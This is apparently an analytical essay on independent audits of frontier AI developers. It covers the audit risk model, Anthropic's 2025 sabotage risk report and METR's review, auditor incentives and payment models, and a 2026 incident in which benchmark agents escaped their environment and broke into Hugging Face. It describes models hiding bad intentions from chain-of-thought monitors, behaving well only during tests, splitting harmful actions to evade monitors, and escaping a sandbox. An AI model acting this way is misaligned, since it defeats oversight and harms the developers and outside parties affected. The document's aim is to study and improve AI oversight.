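If the internal auditors fall short on any of these, the outside auditor cannot use their work. If they pass, the outside auditor still has to test the work before relying on it, partly by redoing some of it. The outside auditor must rely on it less where the risk of error is higher or the work involves more judgement, and remains solely responsible for the final opinion.

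The rule would transfer well to AI. An outside auditor who trusted an internal team might accept its count of suspicious transcripts after rereading a sample. The auditor should be slower to accept the team's view that the remaining risk is low, because that view depends heavily on judgement. A team that reports to the board would have a better claim to objectivity than one that reports to the head of research. Internal teams at leading developers would rarely lack competence, but their methods might be a problem, since there are few established procedures for them to follow.

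Internal auditors can also rely on outside audits. Schuett cites a professional standard under which the head of internal audit should coordinate with outside providers and consider relying on their work. Coordination prevents duplication and helps expose gaps. But if each side relies on the other to check the same point, neither may have checked it.

### The audit risk model

Auditors use a simple formula to decide how much checking to do themselves:

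AR = IR × CR × DR

- **AR, audit risk:** the risk that a material error exists and the auditor fails to report it.
- **IR, inherent risk:** the probability that a material error arises in the first place, before any controls.
- **CR, control risk:** the probability that the company's own controls fail to prevent or correct such an error.
- **DR, detection risk:** the probability that the auditor misses an error that got past the controls. It equals one minus the auditor's detection rate.

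Suppose an auditor wants to keep audit risk to 5%, and estimates inherent risk at 0.8 and control risk at 0.5. The chance that an error arises and gets past the controls is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The acceptable detection risk, the share of such errors the auditor may miss, is therefore 0.05 ÷ 0.4, or 12.5%. If the auditor can't rely on the internal controls at all, control risk is 1 and the limit falls to 0.05 ÷ 0.8, or 6.25%. To halve the miss rate, the auditor usually has to test more or use better evidence.

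When an auditor meets the 5% target, more than 5% of its clean results can still be wrong. If the auditor never raises a false alarm, the clean results are the cases with no error plus the cases with an error that the auditor misses. In the first example, these are 60% and 5% of all cases, so about 1 in 13 clean results is wrong. Without trustworthy controls, they are 20% and 5%, so 1 in 5 clean results is wrong. The quality of the internal controls therefore matters to readers of an audit even when the auditor has met the target.

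The errors that reach an outside auditor are also likely to be harder than average to find, because internal reviewers have removed the obvious ones. An auditor who shares the internal team's tests and assumptions may catch most errors in general but only half of those the team missed. In that case, detection risk is 0.5 and audit risk is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%. This is a strong reason to include some robustness work alongside confirmation.

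Such numbers are hard to set for AI. Financial auditors have a long record of comparable accounts and past errors, and even they often use "low", "medium" and "high" instead. AI developers have published few comparable risk reports, and their models and methods keep changing. Bowman points out that safety arguments in other industries draw on decades of experience with how often things fail, which AI safety lacks. Material errors are also harder to define for AI. An accountant can compare a misstatement with a company's profits, but two competent reviewers can disagree about whether an AI risk is low without either being mistaken.

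Control risk is perhaps the easiest of these quantities to measure, because a company can plant known errors and count how many its reviewers find. Anthropic has done something similar by training models with hidden flaws and asking teams to find them. METR considered this promising but thought the flaws in those trials were too broad and easy to trigger to show whether the teams would catch subtle ones. Another difficulty is that a model that recognises tests might behave well during them and badly afterwards. The formula is still useful for AI because an auditor who uses it has to state how much trust the internal review deserves, even if only as a rough range.

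### Anthropic's 2025 pilot

In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on sabotage risk, together with two reviews of the report, one internal and one by METR. Sabotage risk is the risk that a model, acting on its own and against its developer's intentions, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. The report focused on Claude Opus 4 and examined nine possible routes to harm, such as tampering with safety research, poisoning the training data of future models and copying itself out of the company. Anthropic (2025) concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible".

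The internal reviewers came from Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. According to Bowman, they had access to all the same information as the report's authors, fact-checked the report and analysed many of the results themselves. METR, which had no financial relationship with Anthropic, saw the full report without redactions and could put questions to many parts of the company.

| | Internal team | METR |
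|---|---|---|
| What it saw | All the information available to the report's authors | The unredacted report, the internal review in draft, sample test data, other internal documents and staff's answers to questions |
| What it accepted | The conclusion about the level of risk | The conclusion about the level of risk, and the redactions |
| What it doubted | Some of the framing, arguments and evidence | Whether the model could hide bad intentions, how far to trust the alignment tests, and how hard some kinds of sabotage would be |

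METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) mostly agreed with Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks. But METR thought the model might be able to pursue a simple bad goal without writing anything about it in its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Opus 4 might also recognise a test without mentioning it, which would make good results on alignment tests less reassuring. METR further objected that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. It considered these three issues significant, but did not think they overturned Anthropic's conclusion, mainly because of experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited capabilities.

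METR's most useful contribution may have been a question about training. It asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its chain of thought. Such penalties can teach a model to stop mentioning bad intentions without removing them, which makes monitoring the chain of thought less reliable. Anthropic first replied that such penalties had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again and found that this might not be true. It revised parts of the report and acknowledged "internal miscommunications" that became clear only because of METR's questions. It also said that working with METR had sped up changes in its practices.

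The error came to light when METR wrote down the assumptions its conclusion would depend on and asked the company to confirm each one. An internal team could do the same, and the company's team had at least as much access as METR, but insiders may not think to question something their colleagues treat as settled.

METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. To test the company's answers, it asked to interview employees who had not seen those answers. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately, but by the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's answers. A single interview might reveal a crude falsehood, but it would probably miss an error confined to another team.

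The two reviews also did not provide fully independent confirmation. METR received a draft of the internal review soon after starting its own, which presumably saved time but may also have influenced what it looked for. METR's published review contains no assessment of the internal team's objectivity, competence or method, although ISA 610 would require one before a financial auditor relied on such work. METR again received a draft of the internal team's review when it examined a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

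If the two teams had worked separately, the overlap between their findings could have given a rough estimate of how many flaws both had missed. Suppose one team found 10 flaws and the other found 12, with 6 in common. The second team would have found 60% of the first team's flaws. If its 12 flaws were also 60% of all flaws, there would be about 20 in total, and both teams would have missed about 4. This method assumes that the teams work independently and that all flaws are about equally easy to find. Sharing a draft tends to increase the overlap, which makes the number of missed flaws look smaller than it is.

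The pilot shows that an outside reviewer can find an important error that people with better access have missed, and that a developer can arrange such a review without publishing its secrets. It cannot show how often outside reviewers find such errors. The stakes were also low. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise as practice for later obligations. Opus 4 had not reached the capability threshold at which Anthropic's policy would have required such a report, so an unfavourable review would not have forced the company to withdraw a product. A developer might answer questions less openly if a valuable release depended on the review.

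The published reviews also understate how much the reviewers found. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, compared with 3 and 9 in the final version. A few of the final issues were new, but Anthropic had dealt with many of the earlier ones by revising its report. Counting only the criticisms in a final review would therefore miss mistakes that the developer had already fixed.

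### Reviews of compliance with a safety framework

Anthropic's pilot examined whether a judgement about risk was sound. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) considers the narrower task of checking whether a developer keeps the commitments in its safety framework. The paper distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether those commitments are good enough. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews. Illinois will require an audit with a similar focus from 2028.

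Homewood and colleagues set out six choices and suggest three levels of ambition for each:

| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | The same, with an AI evaluation firm | The same, with several kinds of specialist |
| Evidence | Documents about how the company is meant to run, such as organisation charts and board minutes | Also records of its procedures, and staff interviews | Also daily operations and technical systems |
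| Standard | The framework as written | A short list of specific controls | A detailed list of controls |
| Publication | The fact that a review took place | The overall result, with a summary for selected outsiders | A public summary, with details for selected outsiders |
| Response to a failure | No delay to any plans | Some actions wait until the company complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until it complies in more key areas |
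| Timing | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The choice of standard matters because frameworks often contain vague promises. A company that says it "may" consult outside experts complies whether or not it consults them. A control turns a promise into something a reviewer can check. For example, a promise to keep a safety argument accurate after a model's release could become a requirement that two named people monitor the argument and that the main threats be reviewed every quarter. The reviewer then tests a random sample of these controls. However, a company may follow the list of controls and neglect a new danger that is not on it.

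A company that wants a meaningful review has to give reviewers fairly extensive evidence before its other choices about the review make much difference. An AI evaluation firm adds little if the reviewers see only organisation charts and board minutes, and a detailed list of controls is useless without the records needed to test those controls.

Homewood and colleagues think leading developers could manage either of the two less demanding levels in a first review. The minimalist level would tell outsiders very little. A reviewer might confirm that a safety committee exists without learning whether it ever delayed a release, and the public would learn only that a review had taken place. The middle level is a more useful minimum because reviewers can compare procedures with what staff say happens, and outsiders learn the result.

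Companies tend to tidy up before an audit, and Homewood and colleagues note that this can be an advantage when a review is tied to a release, because extra care is most valuable then. But long gaps between releases could leave problems undiscovered, and the company will resist a review that might delay a launch. They recommend annual reviews, even at the highest level of ambition, because of the cost of more frequent ones. An internal team could cover the months between outside reviews and make them cheaper by doing its own review first and fixing simple problems.

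### Whether a commissioned audit weakens internal effort

Hiring an auditor could make a developer's own staff less careful. Managers might cut the internal team because someone else now does the checking, and reviewers might pass a doubtful result, assuming the auditor will catch any mistake. A clean audit could also create a false sense of security. Homewood and colleagues point out that an auditor's findings can increase a company's legal liability if it knew of a danger and did not act. This gives the company a reason to write less down, which makes internal review harder too.

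But outside audits may also strengthen a developer's internal review. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees tended to perform better when they expected an audit, and note that staff may tell an outside reviewer about problems they have not raised with senior management. In Anthropic's pilot, METR's questions led the company to investigate its own training more closely. Most of this evidence comes from other industries, and the pilot was a single case with a cooperative developer, so the effect of routine audits remains uncertain.

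Under the audit risk model, the objection that outside audits make internal teams complacent is most serious when the auditor is weak. With inherent risk at 0.8 and control risk at 0.5, a company without an outside audit has a 40% chance of an uncorrected material error. If complacency raises control risk to 0.7, a good auditor who misses 12.5% of errors still reduces the overall risk to 7%, but a weak auditor who misses 80% of them leaves it at about 45%, which is worse than having no outside audit.

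A developer that commissions a superficial audit and relaxes its own checks could end up less safe while looking more trustworthy. Outside auditors can guard against this by assessing the internal review team at every audit and telling the board if the team has lost staff, authority or access since the last one. ISA 610 requires a similar assessment from financial auditors who want to use internal auditors' work.

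## Choosing and paying the auditor

Some outside auditors miss errors because they lack the skill to find them. Others have a reason not to look too hard, because the company they are checking chose them, pays them and will decide whether to hire them again. Auditors in most industries work on those terms. In AI, outside evaluators are funded mainly by philanthropy and payments from developers, and the developers decide which evaluators get access.

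### How an auditor becomes lenient

Before signing a contract, a developer that wants a review of its safeguards can talk to several firms, read their past reports and choose the one least likely to report problems. Strict firms then win less work, so lenient firms do more of the audits even if no auditor ever changes a finding.

Once an audit firm has a contract, it wants to keep the client. Suppose the work earns the firm $1 million a year in profit and would normally continue for five more years. If a critical report makes the client 30 percentage points more likely to leave, honesty has an expected cost of $1.5 million. Suppose a false clean report would cost the firm $10 million in penalties and lost reputation if exposed. At a 5% chance of exposure, leniency has an expected cost of only $0.5 million, so it is more profitable than honesty until the chance of exposure passes 15%. A regulator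 could therefore encourage honesty by making exposure more likely or by stopping the client from dropping the firm.

Few auditors would make this calculation deliberately, but one who depends on a client's goodwill may find the client's explanations more convincing than a stranger would.

Side contracts increase the pressure on an auditor to be lenient. If a firm earns more from advising a developer than from auditing it, a critical audit puts the larger income at risk. The firm may also have to judge controls that it helped design.

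People who move between auditors and developers can have conflicts of interest. An evaluator who hopes for a well-paid job at a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it, and one who has just left a developer may be judging friends' work while still owning shares in the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. They also want lead auditors to hold no direct stake in the company under audit, and everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. But the field is small, and a long cooling-off period could exclude many of the people who know enough to help, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could instead work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task. Shares are also a problem, because former staff of a private company often can't sell theirs at short notice.

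An auditor who refuses all fees still needs the AI developer's permission to see its next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that this may put evaluators under implicit pressure to avoid findings that could lead developers to deny them future access.

Research in other fields supports much of this account. Short and Toffel reviewed studies of financial auditors and of monitors who check factories or compliance with government rules. Monitors tended to be more lenient when they had a long relationship with the firm, could sell it other services, were paid directly by it, had less training or faced more competition. Competition could have this effect because the paying customer may want a lenient report.

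### The Gujarat pollution-audit experiment

Most studies of auditor independence compare auditors who differ in many other ways. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) instead changed the audit rules for randomly chosen factories and measured the effects.

Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years, they could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and they could lose their certification for false reports. But plants reported paying an average of about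 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat during the 2009 and 2010 audit years. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

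- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to accept the result.
- **Central payment.** A common pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- **Re-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges returned to a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
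- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter received 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old rules. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

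| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Excess of readings within the legal limit in audits, compared with re-checks | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |
| Share of dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Share of dust readings just under the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported 7% of dust readings as above the limit, while the re-checks found that 59% were. Auditors seem to have favoured figures just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, which would satisfy the regulator without looking suspiciously good.

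The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more violations at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement did not come merely from recruiting more honest firms. The dust readings show that some false reporting continued.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and there was no clear change in air pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the estimated difference, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings.

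The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, probably because they had the most to fear from the regulator. It threatened closure or cut off power in over 70% of its actions against plants with readings more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of those against plants with readings less than 1.5 times the limit. More honest reports apparently changed behaviour mainly where somebody was likely to act on them.

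The experiment can't show how much each of the four parts contributed, because every plant under the new rules got the whole package. The 473 plants were too few to test the parts separately. The accuracy bonus started a year later than the rest, and reported pollution then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, only at the plants under the new rules. This suggests the bonus helped, but the estimate depends on assumptions about how pollution would otherwise have changed.

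The parts also support each other. Without re-checks, auditors might have simply kept the higher pay or passed it back to the plants as a discount. Re-checks would do less if plants could still choose an auditor known for leniency. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements. A policymaker who copies only the cheapest part therefore shouldn't expect an 80% reduction.

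Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, though they left out some costs of cutting pollution. They caution that the results could weaken over a longer period, for example if the people doing the re-checks began to collude with auditors.

Parts of this system would transfer well to AI. If the developer kept the same model version available, a second team could rerun a sample of an auditor's benchmark tests, and the auditor's pay could depend on how closely the results matched. A judgement that a model poses low risk is harder to check because there is no agreed measurement to compare it with. For such work, a regulator might plant known errors in the evidence and reward auditors who find them. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar theoretical proposal, in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something and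 sees whether the monitor reports it.

### Who pays and who inspects in factory audits

Evidence from a much larger set of audits suggests that both payment and the individual auditors matter. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 inspections of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried out all the inspections, checking whether suppliers to international brands followed rules on matters such as child labour, wages and fire safety.

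Auditors found an average of 6.5 violations per audit. They found 8% fewer when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did. The researchers compared audits of the same factory over time, so permanent differences between factories do not explain the gap. However, who paid was not assigned at random, and the researchers included it only as a control while studying the auditors themselves.

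Audit teams found 4% fewer violations when they included someone who had inspected the factory before. Returning auditors may get friendly with managers or keep looking at the same problems. More experienced teams found more violations, though each further year of experience added less. Training in auditing skills also helped, but a graduate degree made no clear difference. Compared with all-male teams, all-female teams found about 5% more violations and mixed teams about 7% more.

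Nobody re-inspected these factories to establish the true number of violations. A longer list could mean that the team was more thorough or that it was more willing to record trivial faults. The Gujarat study is stronger on this point because its researchers had independent measurements.

The payment effect was also far smaller than the effect of the whole Gujarat package, possibly because the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. A factory that paid for its audit usually had less control over the process than a Gujarat plant that hired its own auditor. If that explains the difference, taking the choice of auditor away from the company may matter more than changing who pays, but the two studies are too different to settle the question.

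### Payment and appointment models for AI

Proposals for AI combine different answers to two questions: where the money comes from, and who picks the auditor.

| Model | Who pays | Who picks the auditor | Working example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | The developer | The developer | EU audits of large online platforms, where the platform pays |
| Pooled fund | Developers, through a common fund | The fund's managers | Close to Gujarat's central pool, though the researchers raised that money |
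| Levy | Developers, through a compulsory charge | A public or industry body | None yet for frontier AI audits |
| Insurer pays | The insurer, from premiums | The insurer | None yet for frontier AI audits |
| Regulator appoints | The developer, a fund or the state | The regulator | Gujarat's assigned auditors come close |
| No fee | Donors | Auditor and developer, by agreement | METR |

Having the developer pay the auditor is the easiest model to start, because it needs no new institution and each developer can hire a specialist who suits its systems. But it leaves in place all the pressures on the auditor to be lenient, so its defenders rely on rules to contain them. The EU's Digital Services Act already uses this model. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must not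 have sold the company other services related to the matters under audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It can't carry out these audits for the same company for more than ten consecutive years, or accept a fee that depends on the result.

These rules deal fairly well with side contracts and direct payment for a clean report. They do less about selection and repeat business, because the platform still picks the auditor, and the auditor may want to keep the client for ten years. They also would not stop an auditor from earning most of its income from one company.

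Brundage and colleagues want audit firms to avoid such dependence, but this would be hard in frontier AI. Other industries often treat 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees as the point at which one client threatens its independence. An auditor whose only clients were the six signatories of the White House accord, all paying equal fees, would get about 17% of its income from each. It would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to get below 15%, and eleven to get below 10%. In practice, auditors would have to take on other work too, which could help as long as it did not include advising the same developers.

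Developers could pay into a common fund, either voluntarily or through a compulsory levy, that hires auditors at set rates. An auditor would then lose no fees for writing a harsh report, and a developer could not save money by choosing a cheaper and shallower audit. But if the fund's managers come from the developers, they may prefer auditors who are easy on the whole industry. If payment is voluntary, a developer that dislikes its audit can also stop paying.

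A compulsory levy makes reluctant developers contribute and prevents them from withdrawing. Even a low rate could raise a useful amount: 0.1% of $100 billion in combined revenue would bring in $100 million a year, comparable to the £66 million annual budget that Brundage and colleagues give for the UK's AI Security Institute. But a levy would probably need legislation, and lawmakers would have to decide how to divide the cost. A charge based on revenue is simple, but a small company with a dangerous model would pay little towards an expensive audit.

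**Insurers.** An insurer that covers a developer's losses could lose money if an auditor misses a problem, so it should want an accurate report. This incentive applies only to losses it has agreed to cover. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI harms from their policies, and no ordinary policy could pay for the worst catastrophes. Brundage and colleagues think insurance is most plausible for the operational risks of businesses using AI, and less so for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Auditors working for insurers might therefore examine the risk of customer data leaks more closely than the risk that a model could help someone make a weapon.

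If a regulator picks the auditor, an audit firm that wants more work has to impress the regulator. Stein and colleagues argue that auditors selected by a company may be lenient to win their next contract, while publicly appointed auditors have to show that their work is good. However, the regulator needs enough expertise to recognise good work, and public tendering can be slow. Publicly appointed auditors may also still have conflicts of interest, for example if they consult for the company.

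Random assignment would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, where dozens of firms could measure the same pollutants. A draw from all AI auditors might give a biosecurity review to a team that knows only software. A regulator could instead draw from a shortlist of firms with the right skills and no conflicts. It would probably also have to appoint the chosen firm for several years, since a new auditor needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex fields such as financial auditing. To keep auditors from becoming too familiar with the developer, the firm could change the people on its team during the contract, which would fit with Short and colleagues' findings on returning auditors.

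METR takes no payment from the developers it reviews, so it loses no fees if a review is critical. METR says it relies on donations, but donors may not give enough to fund regular audits of every developer, and they may have their own views about AI. METR also still has ties to developers, which have given it model access and tokens (the units in which they charge for use) for its evaluations, research and engineering.

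METR states on its donation page that it can't accept gifts made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. But Elizabeth Barnes wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to some donations from individual employees. These donations would not come from senior decision-makers and would make up less than half of METR's funding. The policy may have changed between the two statements. Barnes also acknowledged that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and that fundraising limited its recruitment, especially as pay rose at the AI companies it competes with for staff.

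Brundage and colleagues recommend none of these models yet, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. In January 2026, they called for progress by the end of the year in moving auditors away from direct financial dependence on developers. For now, changing who chooses the auditor looks most important. A developer has less influence over the findings if it cannot dismiss the auditor, even when it pays the fee. An auditor who takes no fee still partly depends on the developer if they need an invitation to return.

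### Which audits should public bodies do?

A public body can avoid any commercial relationship with the developer by doing the audit itself. It can't do everything, so Stein and colleagues propose a three-step method for dividing the work, based on their comparison of nine auditing regimes.

The first step is to judge how critical the audit is, based on how severe and uncertain the risks are, how much verification costs and how sensitive the evidence is. Critical audits need the independence of a public body or an auditor it appoints. The second is to identify who has the staff, skills and access for the audit, or could build them efficiently. This capacity matters more when there are many audits. The third is to choose the type of auditor that best fits the task.

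Testers may examine a model's internal workings or use extensive extra tools to find out whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. There are few standard methods for such a test, and its results might help an attacker. Stein and colleagues would give this work to public bodies or experts those bodies appoint, perhaps in a joint team with senior people from the developer.

Private auditors in other industries already do work similar to governance audits, and the evidence governance audits use would seldom endanger the public if it leaked. The paper proposes leaving these audits to a private market under public oversight, along with most security audits and with black-box tests such as standard benchmarks. The public body would set quality standards and penalise auditors who fell short.

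This is a sensible way to use scarce public staff, but it still takes many of them. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States would need hundreds of people for AI audits. They expect that, if the risks prove serious, trying to draw dangerous behaviour out of one model might occupy an expert team of 10 to 100 people for a month. They suggest funding public institutes and outside auditors through a mix of taxes and industry fees.

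The comparison gives the recommendation limited support because it assumes that a regime works well if its auditors suit the conditions they face. A poor arrangement can therefore count as a precedent as easily as a good one. For example, one of the nine regimes is the oversight of credit ratings, a field that performed badly before the 2008 financial crisis and in which bond issuers commonly pay the agencies that rate them.

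The scoring is also rough. The researchers measured public concern by the number of Google News results, and uncertainty partly by the length of technical standards. They rated each factor low, medium or high and averaged the ratings on a scale from 1 to 3. Accounting scored 1.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. Advanced AI could score anywhere from 1.7, a little above accounting, to 2.86, above nuclear cybersecurity. The recommendation for heavy public involvement therefore depends on judging that AI belongs near the top of that range, which nine case studies can't establish.

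### Finding people who can do the work

An independent auditor is of little use if they don't know what to look for, and few people have both kinds of expertise the work requires. AI evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while professional auditors know how to test a company's controls, trace a claim back to records and judge whether the evidence is complete.

Suppose a developer claims that it monitors everything its AI agents do inside the company. A professional auditor might compare the monitoring records with a full list of agent runs and discover that the monitoring system never received one department's runs. An AI evaluator might find that the monitor misses harmful actions when an agent splits them into small, innocent-looking steps. Either specialist working alone could miss the problem the other found and approve a system with a serious flaw.

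Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could bring in specialist subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole result. The lead auditor must know enough to spot gaps between the specialists' tasks, or the team could still miss a problem. Staff are also scarce. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluations.

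Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the White House accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore fulfil the same commitment with very different audits. The companies are due to hire auditors by the end of December, so the missing definitions could affect the first round of contracts.

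Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses. Her criticism is about what the accord leaves out and does not depend on her expertise or good faith. Her remedies deserve more caution, because minimum qualifications and accreditation could bring business to established firms like hers and keep out small research groups. She does acknowledge that both technical evaluators and assurance professionals are needed, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

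### Accreditation and a body that audits auditors

Accreditation would give buyers and regulators some evidence that an auditor is competent. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and further qualifications in fields such as biosecurity or information security. Organisations could earn accreditation through their qualified staff and quality controls. People without a qualification could still do limited technical work, so the system would not immediately exclude academics and other newcomers.

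Some firms are already combining the two kinds of expertise. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. It pairs a SOC 2 examination, a common review of a company's security and related controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. The offering is designed for products that businesses use and would cover only part of what a frontier developer's auditor has to check.

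Accreditation can't guarantee honesty. The Gujarat auditors had relevant degrees and government certificates, but under the old rules they still reported compliance far too often. A regulator that withdraws certificates also needs a way to find out which auditors should lose them.

Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit body to oversee AI auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The AI version would set standards subject to government approval, inspect audits, and fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. It could pay higher salaries than a government department, which would help it compete for staff. To make capture harder, its board would include many members from outside the AI and audit industries, and several governments might be able to appoint and remove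 members.

The body's most useful power might be to have a second auditor repeat part of an audit with the same access. This would check AI auditors' work, as the surprise visits did in Gujarat, but it would be harder to arrange. The second team would need the same confidential records and model version, and developers may object to another group seeing their secrets. A disagreement about a measured result would usually expose a mistake, but the two auditors might disagree about the level of risk without either having made one.

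Such a body needs legislation and time to recruit. Until then, Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public reports on the quality of audits, including how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. These reports could warn customers about weak auditors, but they could not force a developer to stop using one.

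Oversight that exposed auditors to unlimited liability could also drive good ones away. An audit firm is usually much smaller than a frontier developer, and a developer whose share price fell after a critical report could ruin the firm with a lawsuit. Auditors might then avoid the most dangerous systems, where outside checks are most valuable. Brundage and colleagues favour limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. They warn against protection so broad that neither the developer nor the auditor is liable when something the audit covered goes wrong.

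## Scope, time and the right to publish

Even a skilled auditor with no conflict of interest can mislead readers if the developer lets the auditor examine only part of a problem or publish only part of the findings. The two sides set these limits before the work begins, in a contract or written understanding called the engagement agreement.

### What an engagement agreement settles

The audit agreement sets the questions and the period they cover. After an incident, an auditor could ask what the model did or whether the staff in charge responded well. Managers negotiating the terms may prefer the question about the model, and dates that leave out the weeks when somebody missed a warning.

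A narrow scope lowers the detection rate even if the auditor does excellent work within it. Suppose a material error is equally likely to lie in any of ten areas, and the agreement covers six. An auditor who finds 80% of the errors in those six areas will find 48% of errors overall (0.6 × 0.8). But a small team can answer a few narrow questions within weeks, and a developer might never agree to an open-ended inquiry.

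The agreement also determines how many days the auditor gets and whom they may interview. In two days an auditor can read the records a developer has selected, but may not discover that others are missing. By comparison, one METR staff member spent three weeks in 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems, and METR reports that this exposed several new vulnerabilities. Interviews usually reveal more if the auditor picks the people and no manager is present.

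The remaining terms cover what the developer may redact from the report, who receives the full version, and whether the auditor may tell readers that something is missing. In its autumn 2026 assessments of Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. If an auditor lacks this right, readers could mistake a heavily redacted report for a complete one.

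### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with a benchmark called ExploitGym. Agents taking the test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its agents were responsible. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI also announced that METR would carry out an outside assessment of the models' behaviour.

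Three people did the work: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe the terms as well as the findings. On July 29 they and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

- Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only test them?
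- What prompts and instructions did the agents receive?
- What were the agents' key actions, and in what order?
- What was the agents' reasoning, and how did it change?
- Did the agents take active steps to conceal what they were doing?
- Did they collaborate significantly, and how?
- Did the nature of the benchmark contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the question about the benchmark. The other six questions resembled ones METR had proposed the day before in a post on how outsiders should investigate such incidents. METR had also wanted to know whether an incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. The agreement left these questions out. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation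 and planned fixes.

OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives it as July 7 to 13, and nearly all the transcripts the investigators reviewed come from those days. OpenAI said it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to an internal software service that day. The investigators had no mandate to confirm this. They had better support for the end date, because Hugging Face reported cutting the agents off on July 13 and the transcripts were consistent with that.

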